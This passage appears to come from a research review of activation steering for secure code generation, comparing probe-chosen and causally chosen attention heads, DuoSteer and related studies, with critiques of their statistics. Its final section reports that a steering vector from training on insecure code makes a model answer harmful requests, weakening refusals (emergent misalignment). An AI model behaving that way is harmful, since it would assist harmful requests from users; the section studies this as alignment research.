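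$$\delta^{(h)} = \mathcal{L}_{h \leftarrow 0}(r_{\text{secure}} \mid p) - \mathcal{L}_{h \leftarrow 0}(r_{\text{insecure}} \mid p),$$

and the head's causal effect is the change from the preference $\delta^{\text{base}}$ of the intact model, averaged over pairs:

$$\Delta^{(h)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta^{(h)} - \delta^{\text{base}}\right].$$

For example, suppose the intact model gives the secure completion an average of −0.50 and the insecure one −0.55, a preference of 0.05 for the secure completion. With one head turned off, the averages are −0.62 and −0.60, a preference of −0.02. Turning off the head lowers the preference by 0.07, so the head normally increases the model's preference for the secure completion.

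For each type of flaw, Yan and Yao ran this test on the 256 heads (of 1,024) with the most accurate probes. They compared the ranking by probe accuracy with the ranking by causal effect, using a Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was between −0.072 and 0.023 for every type of flaw, and none differed significantly from zero. The head with the largest effect ranked between about 65th and 250th by probe accuracy.

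So probe accuracy poorly predicts which heads favour secure code. The result is weaker evidence that informative heads have no influence, because the heads are ranked by signed effect. If half the informative heads strongly favoured secure code and the other half strongly favoured insecure code, the correlation would still be near zero. Correlating probe accuracy with the absolute size of the effect would test whether more informative heads have more influence.

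The measure also averages over every token in the completion. If switching off a head halved the probability of the one token that makes a 100-token program secure, the average would change by only 0.007. Most pairs differ in many other places, so a head that affects coding style could easily have a larger measured effect. A head can also look unimportant because another head supplies the same information. Yan and Yao note that switching off heads one at a time can't measure such interactions.

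### Steering with sampled pairs

Yan and Yao then used their sampled pairs to steer the model. They computed the mean-difference direction $\mathbf{v}$ from insecure to secure code, divided each of its components by that activation's standard deviation $\sigma$, and added the result at every token the model wrote:

$$\mathbf{x}_t \leftarrow \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\sigma}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. They tried this at the heads with the most accurate probes and at the heads that the knockout test ranked highest. In a third method, called DuoSteer, they also added their correctness direction at heads chosen by a separate knockout test. The evaluation used 274 new tasks, with CodeQL judging security and GPT-4.1 judging correctness. Each cell gives the percentage of programs that were vulnerable, then the percentage that were correct:

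| Type of flaw | No steering | Probe-chosen heads | Causally chosen heads | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| Improper certificate validation | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
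| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 |

Steering at causally chosen heads left fewer vulnerable programs than steering at probe-chosen heads for all five types of flaw. But the comparison didn't hold steering strength equal. For cross-site scripting, where the gap was largest, the strength was 2 at the causally chosen heads and 1 at the probe-chosen ones.

The advantage also shrinks once correctness counts. Yan and Yao combine the two rates in a joint score, the correct share multiplied by the share that isn't vulnerable. On this score, probe-chosen heads did better for three of the five types. For unsafe deserialization, for example, they scored 54.0 against 44.1. (The joint score equals the share of programs that are both secure and correct only if the two properties are independent. If half the programs are secure and half are correct, the score is 25%,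 but the true share could be anything from 0% to 50%.)

DuoSteer's best result was on unsafe deserialization, where the number of vulnerable programs fell from 33 of 51 to none and the number judged correct rose from 30 to 48. The unit test pass rate also rose, from 62.7% to 88.2%. This is strong evidence that the directions can change the model's code. It doesn't show that the model represents the danger, because a vector that merely made the model prefer `json` to `pickle` could also eliminate the vulnerable programs.

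It is also unclear why adding the correctness direction reduced the vulnerability rate from 19.6% to zero. Yan and Yao suggest that a correctness direction with a negative cosine similarity to the security direction adds to its effect. But adding such a vector moves the activations towards the insecure end of the security direction, so based on the geometry, we would expect the opposite.

For path traversal, DuoSteer reduced vulnerable programs only from 23 of 70 to 21, and fewer programs worked. The joint score fell by 5.9 points (95% interval −13.7 to +2.8), so there is no reliable gain.

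### How much of the gain is reliable

Yan and Yao chose the steering strength and number of heads for each type of flaw by trying many settings on the evaluation tasks and reporting the best. With only 51 to 70 tasks per type, some settings will look good by chance. As a check, they chose DuoSteer's settings again using 100 separate pairs for each type, then ran the chosen settings on the evaluation tasks. They also repeated the original evaluation with sampling at temperature 0.7 instead of 0. The changes in joint score, in points, were:

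| Type of flaw | Settings chosen on evaluation tasks | Settings chosen on held-out pairs | Original settings, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | +73.3 | +73.3 | +29.9 |
| Cross-site scripting | +38.4 | +35.2 | +47.9 |
| Improper certificate validation | +17.2 | +11.0 | +22.2 |
| Code injection | +4.7 | +0.9 | +8.0 |
| Path traversal | −5.9 | −6.9 | +3.8 |

The two large gains persist in the held-out check, while the gain for code injection nearly disappears. The gain for certificate validation comes entirely from correctness, since the number of vulnerable programs rose from three to four. For unsafe deserialization, DuoSteer's joint score fell from 94.1 at temperature 0 to 39.6 when sampling at 0.7, a more typical setting for everyday use.

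On Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, DuoSteer improved the joint score for all five vulnerability types, again with settings chosen on the evaluation tasks. The improvement was largest for cross-site scripting, where the vulnerability rate fell from 27.5% to 2.0%. For path traversal, the rate fell from 28.6% to 25.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Yan and Yao also tried steering with the weights of a trained probe, which mostly worked less well than the mean-difference direction. At layer 9, the probe's weights reduced the vulnerability rate for unsafe deserialization from 64.7% to 58.8%, while the mean-difference direction reduced it to 39.2%. One reason may be that a probe gives little weight to activations that vary a lot with things other than security, even though changing those activations can still alter what the model writes.

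### Why some flaws respond more than others

Yan and Yao looked for properties of the training pairs that might explain why steering worked better for some types of flaw than others. Steering at causally chosen heads reduced the vulnerability rate most for types with a large share of refactoring pairs, meaning pairs whose two versions differ by a moderate restructuring. The Spearman correlation between this share and the change in the vulnerability rate was −0.90. They propose that averaging over pairs that differ in many places removes token-specific details and leaves a more general direction.

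With only five types of flaw, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. A simpler explanation is also possible, which is that types with higher vulnerability rates before steering had more room to fall. The five types rank in the same order by starting rate as by size of the fall. The rate for unsafe deserialization started highest and fell furthest, while the rate for certificate validation started at only 5.9%. Testing whether the share of refactoring pairs affects the size of the fall would require varying that share within one type of flaw, so that the starting rate stayed the same.

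### Steering with pairs the model didn't write

Directions from human repairs and synthetic pairs can also steer a model, although the effects are usually smaller than Yan and Yao's best results. Yu and colleagues computed a separate correction for each CWE from SVEN's vulnerable and repaired functions. They run a probe for each CWE on the activations as the model writes, and add that CWE's correction only if the probe predicts a flaw. They also shrink the corrections as the code gets longer, because corrections of constant strength damaged the code. The 2026 abstract of *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* describes a related method that intervenes in real time on representations that contribute to vulnerable code.

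For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the mean-difference correction raised the share of programs that CodeQL rated secure from 76.8% to 84.0%, and a small neural network that computed the correction from the current activations raised it to 85.7%. The mean-difference correction added less than one percentage point for the 3- and 14-billion-parameter models. Yu and colleagues measured correctness on a different set of tasks, HumanEval, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 79.9% to 81.4%. This shows that steering didn't damage the model's general coding ability, but it doesn't show whether the additional secure programs worked.

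Wendlinger and colleagues steered six models with the direction from their multiple-choice questions about synthetic pairs. They counted a program as a success only if it was secure and working. On 91 prompts, the success rate rose for all six models. The smallest gain was 0.9 points for StarCoder2 (45.5% to 46.4%), and the largest was 7.5 points for DeepSeek-Coder (52.8% to 60.3%). They used one steering strength throughout and chose the layer using the multiple-choice questions, so these gains don't depend on tuning to the evaluation tasks.

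Subtracting a security direction is a useful control because it should make code less secure, whereas almost any disturbance can reduce the number of flaws by breaking the code. The results from these two studies are mixed. Subtracting the direction lowered the success rate for four of Wendlinger and colleagues' six models and slightly raised it for the other two. Yu and colleagues' reversed mean-difference correction lowered the secure share by 5.0 points for their smallest model and about one point for the larger ones. They added the corrections for different CWEs all at once, and suggest that these partly cancelled each other.

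Lu and colleagues report a much clearer reversal for cryptographic code. They combined the differences from their matched programs into one direction per model and tested it on 200 new prompts, with 30 completions each. Adding the direction to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the share of secure completions from 62.1% to 77.1%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 33.2%. Across five models, adding the direction raised the share by 5 to 15 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 11 to 29 points.

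The effect also extended to kinds of misuse that Lu and colleagues left out when computing the direction, with gains of 3.9 to 13.2 points. These gains are better evidence of something general than gains on the kinds they included, because a direction that only encouraged particular names, such as `SHA256`, should not help with the length of a key. However, all the flaws involve cryptography. The share of completions that were both secure and structurally valid rose by only 2.3 to 9.7 points, and the validity checks didn't test whether the programs gave the right results.

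These studies don't establish whether directions computed from sampled pairs steer models better than directions computed from fixed pairs. Yan and Yao tuned their method separately for each flaw and chose individual attention heads, while Wendlinger and Lu and their colleagues used one direction per model at a single layer. A fair comparison would require computing both kinds of direction for the same model and applying them at the same place and strength on the same tasks.

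### Whether security information matters only at the final layer

*Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, a 2026 preprint by Sandoval and others, offers an explanation for why models write flaws that they can identify when asked. On this account, the early layers detect a risky pattern, but the information has no effect through the middle of the network, and at the final layer pressure to produce fluent, correctly formatted code outweighs it. Steering with a separate vector for each type of flaw reduced insecure code by up to 74%.

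Other studies give some support to the claim that the information is present early. The direction that Melo and colleagues computed from human repairs works as well at layer 3 as at layer 23, although this direction may partly reflect code length. In Wendlinger and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, however, secure and insecure choices were not yet clearly separated at layer 5.

The claim that security information has no effect in the middle layers fits the evidence less well. Wendlinger and colleagues added their security direction to one layer at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and counted how often the model changed its choice between two snippets. It changed many choices at layers 13 to 15 but few at early or late layers. If only the final layer used security information, adding the direction just before that layer should work at least as well as adding it at layers 13 to 15. The main limitation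 is that choosing between two snippets may rely on different layers than writing code does.

A study of vulnerability detection also points to the middle layers. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) replaced activations for vulnerable code with activations for safe code and found that this changed the model's verdict most often at layer 14, and rarely before layer 10. When layer 10 was disabled, the model's detection rate for vulnerable programs fell to 19.3%, but the model still recognised 96.9% of safe ones. A model that had become more inclined to answer "safe" would show the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that layer 10 contains the security information. Both experiments also tested the model on reading code rather than writing it.

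For writing code, Lu and colleagues' direction worked at layer 14 of Llama, and Yan and Yao reduced cross-site scripting from 54.9% to 23.5% by steering at layer 10. These results alone don't show which layer first uses the added vector. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a vector added at layer 14 also reaches the final layer, which might be the first to use it.

A direct test would add the security direction after layer 14 and subtract the same vector just before the final layer. The two changes would cancel unless the layers in between used the added vector, so any change in the code would have to come from those layers.

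Steering at the final layer can succeed even if the flaw originates elsewhere. Yu and colleagues got their best results at the last block of the network. But if $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the vector that the model uses to score token $i$, adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ after the last layer changes the score from $\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{a}$ to

$$\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{a} + \alpha\,\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v},$$

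ignoring a rescaling step. Each token gets the same bonus or penalty wherever it might appear. Such a vector could make `json` more likely than `pickle` in every program, including those where `pickle` is safe. It would reduce flaws without correcting any failure to use security information.

Security also becomes harder to read from the activations near the output. Melo and colleagues' direction ordered only 70% of pairs correctly at layer 27, compared with 87–88% in earlier layers, and *DeepGuard* describes a similar loss. This could mean that formatting displaces the security information, as Sandoval proposes, or that the last layers have already used it to choose the next token. Sandoval leaves open whether the single-layer explanation holds for other architectures and model sizes.

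### A vector from training on insecure code

A direction towards insecure code may also affect a model's answers on other subjects. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a steering vector can have the same effect.

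They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They then gave the same requests, without the answers, to both the original model and the trained copy. The steering vector was the average activation in the trained copy minus the average in the original. They added three times this vector to layers 22 to 25 of the original model while it read a harmful request and began its answer. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with secure code. The table shows the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent on two sets of harmful requests:

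| Model | StrongREJECT (313 requests) | HEx-PHI (300 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on insecure code | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Original with insecure-code vector | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Trained on secure code | 9.9% | 15.0% |
| Original with secure-code vector | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the answers with the secure-code vector were coherent, so garbled text doesn't explain its zeros. But Cao and colleagues didn't scale the two vectors to the same length. In a separate test at other layers, reducing the strength of the insecure-code vector from 2.5 to 1 lowered the share of harmful answers from 37.4% to 0.3%. If the secure-code vector is much shorter, it would change the activations less, which could explain part of the difference. Repeating the comparison with vectors of equal length would resolve this.

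One explanation for the harmful answers is that the insecure-code vector includes something like intent. A programmer can write an insecure function by mistake or plant the flaw deliberately. Training a model to answer ordinary requests with flawed code may give it a general tendency to harm users, as well as a tendency to write insecure code. Vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also produced harmful answers, so the effect doesn't depend on code.

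The vector might instead make the model less likely to refuse. Both sets consist of requests that a model should refuse, and Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusals. Open-ended questions that don't ask for anything harmful would better distinguish harmful intent from weaker refusals.

The vector's construction differs from that of a direction based on sampled pairs. If $p$ is a prompt and $r$ a completion, the two are

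$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{training}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{a}_{\text{trained}}(p) - \mathbf{a}_{\text{original}}(p)\right],$$

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{sampled}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{a}(p, r_{\text{insecure}}) - \mathbf{a}(p, r_{\text{secure}})\right].$$

The training vector comes from comparing two models on the same requests, without answers, so it reflects whatever training changed in how the model processes them. The sampled direction comes from comparing two pieces of code in one unchanged model, so it can include any difference between the two texts, such as length or choice of library, but not changes due to training.

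Intent is less likely to affect sampled pairs than pairs whose insecure version comes from a prompt for flawed code, because both completions in a sampled pair come from a prompt for correct code. Even in sampled pairs, the model might associate insecure code with careless or malicious authors, and that association would become part of the direction.

To test whether a direction from sampled pairs is specific to code, researchers could use it to steer a model towards insecure code while the model answers questions unrelated to programming. The direction would be fairly specific if the model's code became less secure but its other answers stayed harmless. Lu and colleagues could run the same test with their direction, since they have already shown that subtracting it makes cryptographic code less secure.
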